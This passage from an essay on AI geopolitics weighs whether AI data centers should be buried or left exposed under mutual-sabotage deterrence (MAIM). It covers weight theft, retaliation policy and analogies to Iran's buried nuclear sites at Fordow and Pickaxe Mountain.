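Formal limits would work best if they applied to both sides. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. If one country left its clusters exposed while the other buried its own, the first would be easier to coerce. As at Pickaxe Mountain, an agreement would also have to cover construction.

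#### The risk of staying exposed

Many security specialists would oppose deliberately leaving a valuable cluster vulnerable. Thieves could take the model weights, and a hostile government could demand concessions by threatening the site. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds a significant gap in American strategy here and recommends that the United States commit to specific measures, such as sanctions, in response to theft of model weights or attacks on AI infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative to MAIM, in which the United States would harden its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements.

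The objection is much stronger for theft than for bombing. States routinely spy on one another in peacetime, but no nuclear power has bombed another's data center. Delaney's list for supporters of MAIM includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and have a milder option than missiles. A company that took this advice would be accepting the likely theft of its weights to reduce the risk of an unlikely missile strike. It would be more sensible to guard the weights well and leave the buildings on the surface. A rival might then have only missiles left, but it would not be about to lose that option, because the buildings would remain exposed.

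#### Partial protection and faster digging

Fordow's depth alarmed Israel and led it to threaten a strike, but the plant was not deep enough to survive the American raid in 2025. A buried AI cluster would have the same weak points at the surface, on a much larger scale. Burying it could therefore give a rival a reason to attack early without making the chips safe.

According to The Cipher Brief, an organization within the Revolutionary Guards has hardened, camouflaged and buried Iranian facilities since the early 2010s so that Iran can absorb an attack and then rebuild. Under this strategy, partial protection succeeds if enough survives to rebuild from. The strategy suits an AI developer even better, because the developer can copy its most valuable product, the trained model, at almost no cost.

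Threats and sabotage encouraged Iran to build underground at Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain. Emirati interest in data halls inside mountains suggests that data center owners are now reacting the same way.

Hendrycks and Khoja see some benefit in this, because a rival that spends money on hardening has less for AI research. The effect may be small, since burial would add about 14% to the cost of Colossus 2 on the rough estimate given earlier, though the extra construction time might matter more. A threat to bomb AI clusters works only while they are exposed, and it gives their owners a reason to bury them.
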